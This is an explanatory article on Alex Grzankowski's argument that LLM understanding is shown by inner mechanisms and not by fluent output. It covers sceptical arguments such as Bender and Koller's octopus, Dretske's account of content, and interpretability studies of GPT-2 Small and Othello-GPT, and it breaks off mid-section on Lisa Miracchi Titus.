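# Alex Grzankowski on whether large language models understand and mean what they say

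## The question and the sceptics' case

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they can now hold a conversation on almost any subject. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether LLMs understand language or mean anything by the sentences they produce. Alex Grzankowski, a philosopher of mind and language in London, has argued since 2024 that a model's internal processes might show that it understands, but that its fluent output does not. In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) wrote that the answer matters for how far people should trust these systems, how to test them, and whether their makers are on the way to creating something with moral worth of its own.

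Grzankowski took his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. He was a reader at Birkbeck, University of London, before moving to King's College London in September 2025 as Senior Lecturer in Mind and Metaphysics (Daily Nous, *Grzankowski from Birkbeck to King's*, 2025). He is also Associate Director of the University of London's Institute of Philosophy and, according to his King's staff page, *Alex Grzankowski*, directs the London AI and Humanity Project. The AI & Humanity Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which lists the project as an affiliate, describes it as a group of researchers from universities and industry who study how people interact with AI. Much of Grzankowski's earlier work concerns propositional attitudes, which are mental states such as believing or hoping that something is the case, and content, which is what such states represent. His Birkbeck profile, *Alex Grzankowski*,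 lists papers including "Not all attitudes are propositional" (2015) and "Content Pluralism" (2021).

### Three questions

Nearly every argument about LLMs and meaning appeals to how the models learn, which Millière and Buckner (2026) outline in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. Layer by layer, the network adjusts each vector based on the tokens around it, then gives a probability for every token that might come next. Given "To be or not to", it might give "be" the highest probability. Training compares these predictions with how real texts continue, often over trillions of words, and adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet much use for anything else. To turn it into a chatbot, developers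 usually train it further on prompts paired with good responses, and then on people's rankings of rival answers.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from philosophy. Suppose Ana opens the fridge, sniffs a carton and tells her flatmate, "The milk has gone off." Her belief is about the milk, and philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. Her words "the milk" pick out one particular carton, and that relation between words and thing is reference. She may want to get across that it is her flatmate's turn to go to the shop. This is speaker meaning, and it can go well beyond what the English words conventionally mean. If Ana leaves a note instead, the note is also about the milk, but only because people write and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Her belief has original intentionality because it seems to be about the milk on its own.

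"Does the model understand?" can cover three questions: whether the model's inner states have content, as Ana's belief does; whether it understands the language it processes, as her flatmate understands the sentence; and whether it means something by what it writes, as Ana did. An answer to one need not settle the others. A model might have an inner state that represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and still intend nothing by its output. Its sentences might carry their ordinary English meaning, as a photocopied letter does, without the model understanding anything. According to the description of an interview with Grzankowski on Blackman's podcast *Ethical Machines*, he argues that AI may not understand what it is saying but does understand language, which sounds contradictory unless these questions are kept separate.

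### Form without meaning

The best-known sceptical argument predates ChatGPT by more than two years. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller (2020) responded to colleagues who described the models of the day as "understanding" text. They argued that a system that learns from form alone has no way to learn meaning.

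Their argument depends a good deal on how they define form and meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, pixels, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. Let *E* be the set of expressions in a language and *I* the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people talk, such as informing someone or asking for something. Meaning is then a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, the set of pairs (*e*, *i*) where people can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. To understand *e* is to retrieve *i* from it. A further relation, *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning *s*, the part that stays constant from one occasion to the next. Conventional meaning links expressions to intents. Ana chooses a sentence whose conventional meaning suits her purpose, and her flatmate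 infers that purpose from the sentence, the situation and a guess at what is on Ana's mind.

A system that only predicts strings gets *e*'s with no *i* or *s* attached, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn either relation, however much text it sees. They compare it to a model that has learned from all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, but has never seen what any program does when it runs. Their point is that it would be unfair to ask this model to execute a program. Colleagues objected that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accepted that such tests could supply some of the missing connection, provided that the developer equips the learner to recognise them as tests. This concession matters beyond code, because ordinary text is also full of passages that describe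 what people meant by what they said.

In the story that made the paper famous, two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and chat over an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies with great accuracy. O then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, which works well for small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B tended to praise similar messages, so O sends praise and A may well be satisfied. Then an angry bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O cannot help, because it has never connected words with things. Bender and Koller add that A would have discovered the deception at this point if the bear had not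 eaten her.

As a prediction about what machines will be able to do, the story has not held up well. Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models could answer a plea about sticks and a bear without being identified as machines. Millière and Buckner report that these models converse on virtually any topic and reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

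But the catapult episode supports a point that holds up better and doesn't depend on anyone catching the octopus. The exchange goes smoothly because A assumes there is a communicative intent behind O's words and supplies the meaning herself. A successful conversation is therefore poor evidence that the other party understands. Grzankowski shares this worry about mimicry, but he thinks a model's workings can provide the evidence of understanding that is missing from its conversation.

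The story does not establish that O has learned nothing that deserves to be called meaning. That follows only if meaning has to be a link to something outside language, which a philosopher who thinks that a word gets its meaning partly from its relations to other words will not accept. Bender and Koller allow that models learn "some reflection of meaning". They also limit their claim to systems trained only on string prediction, and exempt those whose data explicitly state semantic relations between texts. Today's chatbots have usually also learned from human rankings of their answers, and those rankings arguably carry information about what people wanted when they asked.

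The sceptics' slogan comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender, Gebru and colleagues published in March 2021. They wrote mainly about the social harms of large models, such as the biases that models absorb from web text, but they also stated flatly that no actual language understanding takes place when a model does well on a test of it. They describe a language model as stitching together sequences of words from its training data, based on probabilities of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They argue that the text has no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind behind it, and could not have, since the training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski would later reply that a causal history of this sort does not rule out understanding. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also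 argue that readers supply the coherence they find in the text, because people who meet fluent text in a language they speak automatically picture an author with something to say.

The "parrot" paper supports its claim about tests with experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from the questions. In one of these, which Bender and Koller had already described, the Google language model BERT did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension until Niven and Kao added altered items that each negated one piece of an original. Its performance then dropped to chance. This result shows why a high score alone should not impress anyone, but while it is strong evidence about BERT on that test, it is weak evidence about every language model on every task. The paper also relies on the nature of the training data to answer whether a network contains a model of the world, although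 that is a question about what is inside the network.

### The argument from intentions

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye have since made a sceptical case that depends less on what a system could learn and more on what it takes to say something. They presented an early version at a conference on the interpretation of AI in London in June 2025, which PhilPeople's *Past events* lists as a joint event of Grzankowski's project and the Hong Kong lab. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), they argue that an LLM's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, and that LLMs cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind. If both premises are true, a chatbot's sentences lack even the plain dictionary sense that a reader finds in them, which is a stronger conclusion than a denial of speaker meaning.

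To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman, Sita, who sees something caught in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that she did not say something true. If they are right, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though her audience would most naturally interpret it differently. They think pronouns and words like "tall" depend on the speaker's intention in the same way. A speaker who calls someone "tall" has to have some comparison in mind, because a five-year-old of 130 centimetres is tall for his age but short for a human being.

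Not every word is ambiguous, so they add a more general argument. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and any string could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to settle which conventions she is using. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about a car in British English. Sita need not think about conventions before she speaks. Her intention can be implicit, consisting simply in the fact that a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

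The second premise is that an LLM cannot have even this modest kind of intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that tokenising software divides text for efficiency, regardless of which pieces carry meaning. The same architecture can run on protein data or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for language. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model has would be about which tokens accompany which. They also say that "bat" receives the same vector whether the text is about mammals or cricket, so no inner state involving the vector could settle which kind of bat the model meant.

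That last claim is the weakest. It is true of the vector a token has when it enters the network, but Millière and Buckner explain that later layers revise the vector according to context, which is much of their function. Hattiangadi and Schoubye fall back on the argument that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations, so a difference between two vectors does not by itself amount to a difference in meaning. But the same is presumably true of patterns of firing in Sita's brain, and they credit her with concepts because her inner states correspond to things in the right way and explain what she says. We would have to examine an LLM's inner states to find out whether any of them do the same, because a description of tokenising and training cannot settle it.

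If chatbot output is meaningless, its usefulness needs explaining. Hattiangadi and Schoubye borrow a case from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like writing. A passer-by will read the trail as a sentence, but will readily agree when pressed that it has no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she reads into it ersatz meaning, and think that people benefit from doing the same with chatbots. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets a reply that mentions a bat, is most likely to learn something by taking "bat" to refer to the animal.

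The most direct challenge to the first premise comes from semantic externalism, the view that facts outside a speaker's head determine what her words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words can get their reference from the people who wrote its training text. In an example adapted from their paper, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. She had never heard of Peano before, and the one thing she believes about him is false, since the proof was Gödel's. She still says something about Peano, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. LLMs are trained on words with the same histories of use, so on this view it is a mistake to say that they have access only to form.

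Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but deny that it makes intentions unnecessary. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of the view, held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. A man who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark is not using the name to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this point and suggested that the required intention could be just a general one to belong to a linguistic community, which nobody has shown LLMs to lack. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention would not determine which kind of bat a speaker means. That requires specific intentions, which they have already argued LLMs lack, so their reply to the externalists depends on their second premise.

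Their argument against Cappelen and Dever is stronger. Cappelen and Dever proposed in 2021 that a system can refer, without any appeal to intentions, to whatever was the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Millions of men are called Muhammad, and if a famous boxer of that name dominates the training data, then on this proposal a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.

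Other philosophers have since challenged the intention requirement itself. Millière and Buckner describe two such challenges from 2025. Koch holds that a model's design plays the role Kripke gave to intentions, because developers build LLMs to continue past patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement, arguing that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily and that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass a name along. If either is right, an LLM can refer to Peano without intending to, and its sentences can be about him whether or not the model understands them.

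## January 2024: why fluent answers do not show understanding

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of about 150 pages on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They tested the model on mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology, often with requests so odd that they were unlikely to have appeared in its training text. Grzankowski's *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2024, is a reply to this study.

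In one test, the team asked a text-only version of GPT-4 for code that would draw a unicorn. Bubeck later said on a podcast that the result left him "awestruck", according to Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*. Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning* describes another test, a puzzle about stacking a book, some eggs, a laptop and other objects. GPT-4 suggested laying the laptop on the eggs with its screen facing down, so that its flat surface could support the next layer. *Understanding AI* (2024) also mentions questions about what the characters in invented stories felt or intended, some of which the team made harder by having the characters behave strangely.

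Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of artificial general intelligence. They wrote that one conversation about mathematics reflected "profound understanding", even though GPT-4 had got a formula wrong. They admitted that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal.

Grzankowski calls this approach black-box interpretability because it relies only on a model's inputs and outputs. He thinks it is far better than the method of Blake Lemoine, the former Google employee who concluded that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient because it told him so. He also grants that unusual requests give some protection against memorised answers. He objects to the kind of evidence the study offers, so his objection applies equally to today's models, which are much more capable than GPT-4.

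### Tests made for children and crows

The Microsoft team took many of its ideas from psychologists who study intelligence in people and animals. Grzankowski's first objection is that the tests these psychologists use work only with background knowledge. For example, a psychologist might test whether a child grasps that other people can have false beliefs. The child watches a scene in a model kitchen and points to where some cookies are supposed to be. If she points where a competent adult would, the psychologist concludes that she reasoned as an adult would. That conclusion relies on background knowledge to rule out mimicry or a rigid routine like an insect's.

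Grzankowski answers that we already know a lot about children. Evolutionary biology gives us reason to expect a child's brain to work much as an adult's does, and scientists have examined both and found important similarities. Adults reason when they pass the test, so the best explanation of the child's success is that she reasons too. He says much the same about a crow that bends a bit of straw and uses it to get food out of a bottle.

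We have no such background to support the inference for an LLM, which has learned from a vast amount of internet text and runs on silicon. Grzankowski does not think intelligence requires neurons, and he allows that a model might have an alien kind of intelligence. But we would need a different test to detect that, because the test we use on children relies on their resemblance to adults.

Of the two differences, the training text seems to matter much more than the silicon. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines Martians whose behaviour we cannot tell apart from our own. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work by quite different mechanisms from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians are not intelligent. Presumably we would share no ancestors with them either, so known similarity to us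 can't be the only thing that justifies taking behaviour at face value. But an LLM, unlike the Martians as we imagine them, learned to act as it does from an enormous record of human behaviour, which is full of people displaying the abilities that the tests look for. That gives us a rival explanation of its high score which we don't have for the Martians or the child.

### Clever Hans, the Chinese Room and Block's machine

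Grzankowski's second objection would apply even to a test designed for machines. Nearly everyone accepts that a thing could act intelligently without being intelligent, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether it is intelligent. He examines three famous mimics and concludes that they lack flexibility and what he calls semantic sensitivity. Flexibility is the capacity to learn and to cope with something new. A system has semantic sensitivity if it processes symbols at least partly because of what they mean.

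Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic. When someone asked him for 7 × 2, he tapped his hoof fourteen times. Investigators tested him with and without a crowd, with blinders on and off, and with different questioners. They found that he did well when the questioner knew the answer, because he was reading small cues that people gave unintentionally. His behaviour was flexible, but he had no sensitivity to numbers. Grzankowski admits that more careful observation of behaviour was enough to expose him, which gives the Microsoft team some support.

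Grzankowski takes the second mimic from Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) and retells it as a carnival attraction. A visitor writes a question in Chinese on a small whiteboard, posts it into a box, and gets it back with a sensible reply in perfect Chinese. Inside the box, a very fast English speaker who knows no Chinese compares the marks on the board with a table and follows a flowchart to work out which marks to add. This Chinese Room lacks both flexibility and semantic sensitivity. However, slow replies might reveal that it is a mimic, and the intelligent person inside is a distraction.

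Block's machine has neither problem. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every one in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the questioner types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further remark, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. The machine could chat sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever thing it prints.

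Nobody could build the computer Block describes. Even if the questioner had only a thousand possible remarks at each turn, ten turns would give 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, sequences for the programmers to deal with. Grzankowski mentions estimates that GPT-4 had perhaps 1.7 trillion parameters, which is too few for it to have been a table of that kind. Block's case shows that intelligence does not consist in behaviour, but it doesn't show that behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence in machines people can build. A real horse gives more reason to doubt that evidence than Block's computer does.

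An obvious objection is that the Chinese Room and Block's machine only follow a script, while GPT-4 handled requests that nobody had scripted. Block would have some sympathy with this, since he thought that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, any intelligence it showed would be its own, just as ours belongs to us and not to our parents. Grzankowski agrees that LLMs have made important progress on flexibility, but he thinks they might still lack semantic sensitivity.

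### What the octopus lacks

Bender and Koller's octopus answers telegraph messages on the basis of their patterns. It makes this second deficiency easier to see because it learns as it goes and follows no script, yet most people would still deny that it knows English. Grzankowski considers the explanation that the octopus "likely does not comprehend that the signals possess meaning". He thinks this demands too much and is circular, since it comes close to saying that the octopus must already be an intelligent user of the language to become one.

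Grzankowski attributes the explanation to Bender and Koller, but the wording of both the explanation and the story he quotes comes from a retelling by Coelho Mollo and Millière in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). He is therefore not quite criticizing the original argument. Bender and Koller themselves require that a listener recover the speaker's communicative intent, which may be too much to ask, but it isn't circular in the way Grzankowski describes.

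This does not undermine the rest of his reply. He thinks that, as the story suggests, meaning does not help to explain what the octopus does. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a soprano sings a high note on a word that means love, and a glass shatters. The glass would have shattered even if the same sound had meant something else. What a thinker's states mean, by contrast, should help to explain what the thinker does.

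The octopus is a less clear case than the glass. If "coconut" had meant something else, the islanders would have used the word differently, and the octopus would have learned different patterns and sent different replies. So the meanings of the islanders' words have some effect on what the octopus does, but only through the patterns. Whether that is enough depends on how a state gets its meaning.

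Grzankowski also warns that predicting signals doesn't by itself show that the octopus lacks understanding. He calls it a "mere" next-token predictor, and says in a footnote that the "mere" matters. According to one theory of vision, the brain works by constantly reducing errors in its predictions. If that theory were true, we wouldn't conclude that people only reduce errors and never really see the cup on the table. In the same way, predicting the next token might turn out to be a way of understanding language, so a sceptic has to do more than point out that LLMs predict tokens.

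### Dretske's account

A machine's circuits seem to cause everything it does, so it is hard to see how meaning could affect its behavior. Grzankowski takes his answer from Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Dretske's theory is a form of teleosemantics, the view that what a state represents depends on the function it has acquired, for example through evolution or learning.

Take a creature that eats fruit from trees. Let *S* be a state of its brain, *F* the presence of fruit overhead, and *A* the raising of its arm. Suppose *S* reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead. Dretske then says *S* indicates *F*, much as smoke indicates fire. By his standard, as Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, *S* indicates *F* only if the probability of *F* is one, given *S* and some fixed background conditions. But *S* does not yet represent fruit, any more than smoke represents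 fire.

Now suppose that the creature sometimes raises its arm when *S* occurs, and gets something to eat. The reward strengthens the connection between *S* and the arm movement because *S* indicates fruit. If *S* had indicated wasps' nests, the creature would have learned something different. Learning has recruited *S* to cause the movement because of what *S* indicates, and this gives *S* the function of indicating fruit. On Dretske's account, *S* represents fruit because it has this function. The function also makes mistakes possible, which indication alone does not. If someone hangs a wooden pear in the tree and *S* occurs, *S* fails to perform its function and misrepresents what is there.

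The account also fits a thermostat, where a metal strip bends as the room cools, closes a circuit and turns on the boiler. Here *S* is the shape of the strip, *F* is the temperature and *A* is the boiler coming on. The boiler came on just now because the room got colder. Dretske calls this the triggering cause. A bend in the strip turns on the boiler and not the washing machine because an engineer wired it that way, and the engineer did so because the strip's shape is a good guide to the temperature. This is the structuring cause, and it involves meaning because what the strip indicates is part of why it controls the boiler. In the creature's case, the triggering cause is the fruit that sets off *S*, and the structuring cause is the history that connected *S* to the arm.

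The thermostat's intentionality is derived, like that of Ana's note about the milk, because an engineer gave the strip its job. Grzankowski thinks ordinary computer instructions also have derived intentionality, since a string of bits means "load this address" only because someone designed the machine to treat it that way. The creature's own learning and the evolution of its species, rather than a designer, gave *S* the job of making it reach, so *S* has original intentionality. Grzankowski calls this the "very beginnings of mindedness", which falls short of intelligence, and he doesn't claim to have a full list of what intelligence requires.

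Ludwig objects that on Dretske's account, content comes too late to explain behaviour. *S* comes to cause *A* because it indicated *F* in the past. *S* has the job of indicating *F*, and so represents *F*, only once it already causes *A*. The fact that *S* represents *F* therefore cannot explain why *S* causes *A*.

The best reply is that content still helps to explain behaviour because it points to the past indication that was the cause. Ludwig finds it mysterious why, in that case, we don't just mention the past indication. Perhaps it is because we seldom know the history in any detail, and saying what a state represents is a short way of saying what kind of history it must have had. Ludwig is right, though, that this reply gives up the idea that content is itself a cause. Grzankowski probably doesn't need that idea. He says in a footnote that structuring causes can be used to answer ordinary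 questions about what would have happened if things had been different. If *S* had not gone along with fruit, it would not have come to move the arm, whereas the glass would have shattered whatever the soprano's word meant. That difference is enough to distinguish the creature from the glass, even if "because of what it means" is then a slightly weaker claim than it seems.

### Does training recruit anything?

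LLMs have something in common with both the thermostat and the creature. Engineers design the network and choose its task, but they don't decide which of its inner states will do what. A procedure called gradient descent settles that. It works out how the prediction error *L* would change if each weight *w* changed slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

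*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. Suppose that some activation *S* tends to be high when the subject of a sentence is plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", a text is more likely to continue with "are" than with "is". A stronger connection from *S* to "are" therefore reduces the error, and gradient descent strengthens it because *S* correlates with plural subjects. This looks very much like recruitment, with the plural subject as *F* and a higher probability for "are" as *A*. No engineer chose *S* to play this role, which is why Grzankowski thinks that machine learning opens the possibility of original intentionality in an artificial system.

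Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection, but they note a crucial difference from evolution: mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in the direction that lowers the error. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) raises the same objection to its own claim that gradient descent is a kind of cumulative selection. The difference seems harmless for Dretske's purposes. *S* has to get its job because of what it indicates, but the alternatives don't have to arise at random, just as the engineer didn't choose the metal strip at random.

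A system does not need an evolutionary past either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses Swampman, an imaginary creature that comes into existence with a human's internal organisation but no history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but could acquire it once he began to learn from feedback.

A harder problem is that gradient descent shapes *S* and the uses of *S* at the same time, starting from a network that does nothing useful, whereas Dretske's account suggests that the indicator exists first and then acquires a use. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what a state represents only in a system that already makes organised use of its states, and does not explain how such a system arises. This is a gap in the theory, but Grzankowski asks whether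 trained models have states with content, and by the end of training the models make organised use of their states.

The more serious doubt is about what the states represent. The creature got its reward from fruit, but in the first stage of training an LLM's error depends entirely on text, so training recruits states that indicate whatever helps to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly say that the model's immediate function is to predict tokens, and that it succeeds when it gets the tokens right, whether or not it gets the world right. They think that later training on human feedback can add a function that involves the world. The people who rank a model's answers look for truthfulness, among other things, so the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and a false one is a misrepresentation. But raters can only reward what seems true to them, so the training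 might just as well recruit a state that indicates what raters will believe.

The octopus raises the same difficulty. If it learned from its successes and failures in predicting the islanders' messages, some of its inner states presumably acquired the job of indicating features of those messages. By Dretske's standard, these states have content that helps explain what the octopus sends. So Grzankowski's claim that the octopus lacks semantic sensitivity has to mean that none of its states have the job of indicating what the words are about, such as coconuts and rope. This is true of the octopus by stipulation, but for an actual LLM, someone has to look inside to find out which features its states indicate and whether the model uses them.

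## What has been found inside the models, and what it is about

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and alter a network's activations and weights to find out how it reaches its answers. Grzankowski bases his case on two early experiments of this kind. He thinks one found an unintelligent process behind a correct answer, and that the other may have found a spark of intelligence.

### How GPT-2 Small finds Mary

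Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 Small, a model with about 117 million parameters. They gave it sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", which should end with "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that it does this in three steps:

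1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Attention heads carry out these steps. They copy information from one position in the text to another, and GPT-2 Small has twelve in each of its twelve layers. To find the heads that mattered, the researchers ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with its output for a similar sentence about three unrelated people. If this sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", the preference had depended on that head's original output.

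They found three main kinds of head. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position. S-Inhibition Heads (the S is for "subject") carry this record to the end of the sentence, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from both occurrences of "John". The Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. Four other kinds play smaller parts, including backups that take over if someone disables the Name Movers. The whole circuit has 26 heads.

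To measure how much of the behaviour these heads account for, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with an average that carries no information about the particular names. They scored the result by the logit difference, ln(*P*(Mary)/*P*(John)). The full model averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The circuit scored 0.46 lower, which is 87% of the model's score and odds of about 22 to 1. But it failed their hardest test, a search for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing some groups produced a difference of 3.09. The researchers also left the network's other main components, its multilayer perceptrons, intact, although the model can't do the task without them.

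Grzankowski calls this a "dumb process". A competent speaker might choose "Mary" because John and Mary are the only people in the story, John is doing the giving, and people don't usually give things to themselves. The three steps don't use the verb. He allows that there may be other intelligent ways to complete the sentence, but doesn't think crossing out repeated names is one of them.

He also allows that GPT-2 Small might have original intentionality about word occurrences. On Dretske's account it plausibly does, since training presumably strengthened the connections from the Duplicate Token Heads because their output correlates with repetition. The problem with this process is therefore that its content is about repeated words, whereas competence with "give" would need content about givers and receivers. In support of this reading, Wang and colleagues found that the Duplicate Token Heads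 also attend to earlier occurrences in strings of random tokens, where there are no people or gifts to represent.

A person skimming might use the same shortcut, so a better test of competence is how the model performs when the shortcut fails. Wang and colleagues tried passages that repeat both names, for example by adding a sentence about Mary's good day before John hands over the milk. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, which shows that the model relies on repetition.

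But the model still got most of these sentences right, which the three steps can't explain because they remove both names. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that GPT-2 Small favoured the right name about 89% of the time on similar sentences. It still favoured "Mary" on average when the sentences mentioned her three times, although a rule against the most repeated name would have produced "John". The circuit on its own did even better than the full model, but the researchers traced this to a flaw in the usual test. Isolating the circuit cuts the connections through which the second "Mary" could register as a repeat, so only "John" does.

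The model's remaining success may not be very impressive, since simply avoiding the name nearest the blank would also get these sentences right. Still, GPT-2 Small evidently does more than the three steps. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, reached the same conclusion from the model's mistakes. The circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15% of those it got wrong. When they restored some of the heads the circuit leaves out, the circuit reproduced about 75% of the model's errors on new sentences. Grzankowski's verdict is therefore reasonable for the process Wang and colleagues describe, but less secure for the model.

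### A board inside Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of the discs, which a list of moves does not include.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer GPT model, Othello-GPT, on such lists. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and the tokens did not indicate which squares were neighbours. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves.

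On games they had not seen, the championship version's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time and the random-move version's 0.01%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Othello has far too many possible games to memorise. To check whether memorisation explained the results, Li and colleagues trained another version on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on test games was still only 0.02%.

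They then used probes to look for the board. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations, in this case whether each square is empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Slightly more complex, nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time in the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network, so most of the information came from training.

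A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network might never use it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations in the middle of a game. Let *x* be the activations at some layer, *p*(*x*) the board that the probe reads from them, and *B*′ a board that differs from the real one in a single square, for example with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. They repeatedly applied

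*x*′ ← *x* − *α* · ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from *B*′ and *α* sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent again, but it changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. If the network uses the represented board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on *B*′. It did so with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal ones it included, compared with 2.68 if nobody edited anything. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could ever reach, with 0.06 mistakes against 2.59.

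The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to sort squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of whoever moves next. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer changed a disc from "yours" to "mine", and the predicted moves changed to match, with 0.10 mistakes on average.

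Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, Othello-GPT often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board becomes readable. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find the legal moves when few squares are left. But editing the network's internal board still changed the predictions correctly in these late positions, so the network seems to use the board alongside whatever else it does.

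Grzankowski writes that if Li and colleagues are right that Othello-GPT represents the board, and if this representation guides the network's predictions because of what it represents, then "we have exactly what it takes to establish a real spark of intelligence". Even so, he would not yet call the network an intelligent Othello player.

The editing experiments give good support to the first supposition and show that the representation affects the predictions. They don't directly show that it affects them because of what it represents. On Dretske's account, that depends on why training gave the representation this role. It is reasonable to infer the answer, though, because whether a move is legal depends on the board, so a connection from the represented board to the predicted move would reduce the training error. Li and colleagues also found that, in the version trained on random moves,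 the squares that most affected a prediction were almost always the ones that made the move legal.

### Titus's doubt

Grzankowski says that he and the philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus largely agree, but that she seems more sceptical about whether training produces representations that a model uses in the right way. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) also holds that a system understands only if the meanings of its states help to explain what it does. She thinks what language models do has a simpler explanation. People use words meaningfully and systematically, so facts about which words occur together correlate closely with facts about meaning. A model that is sensitive only to which words occur together will therefore produce text that looks meaningful.

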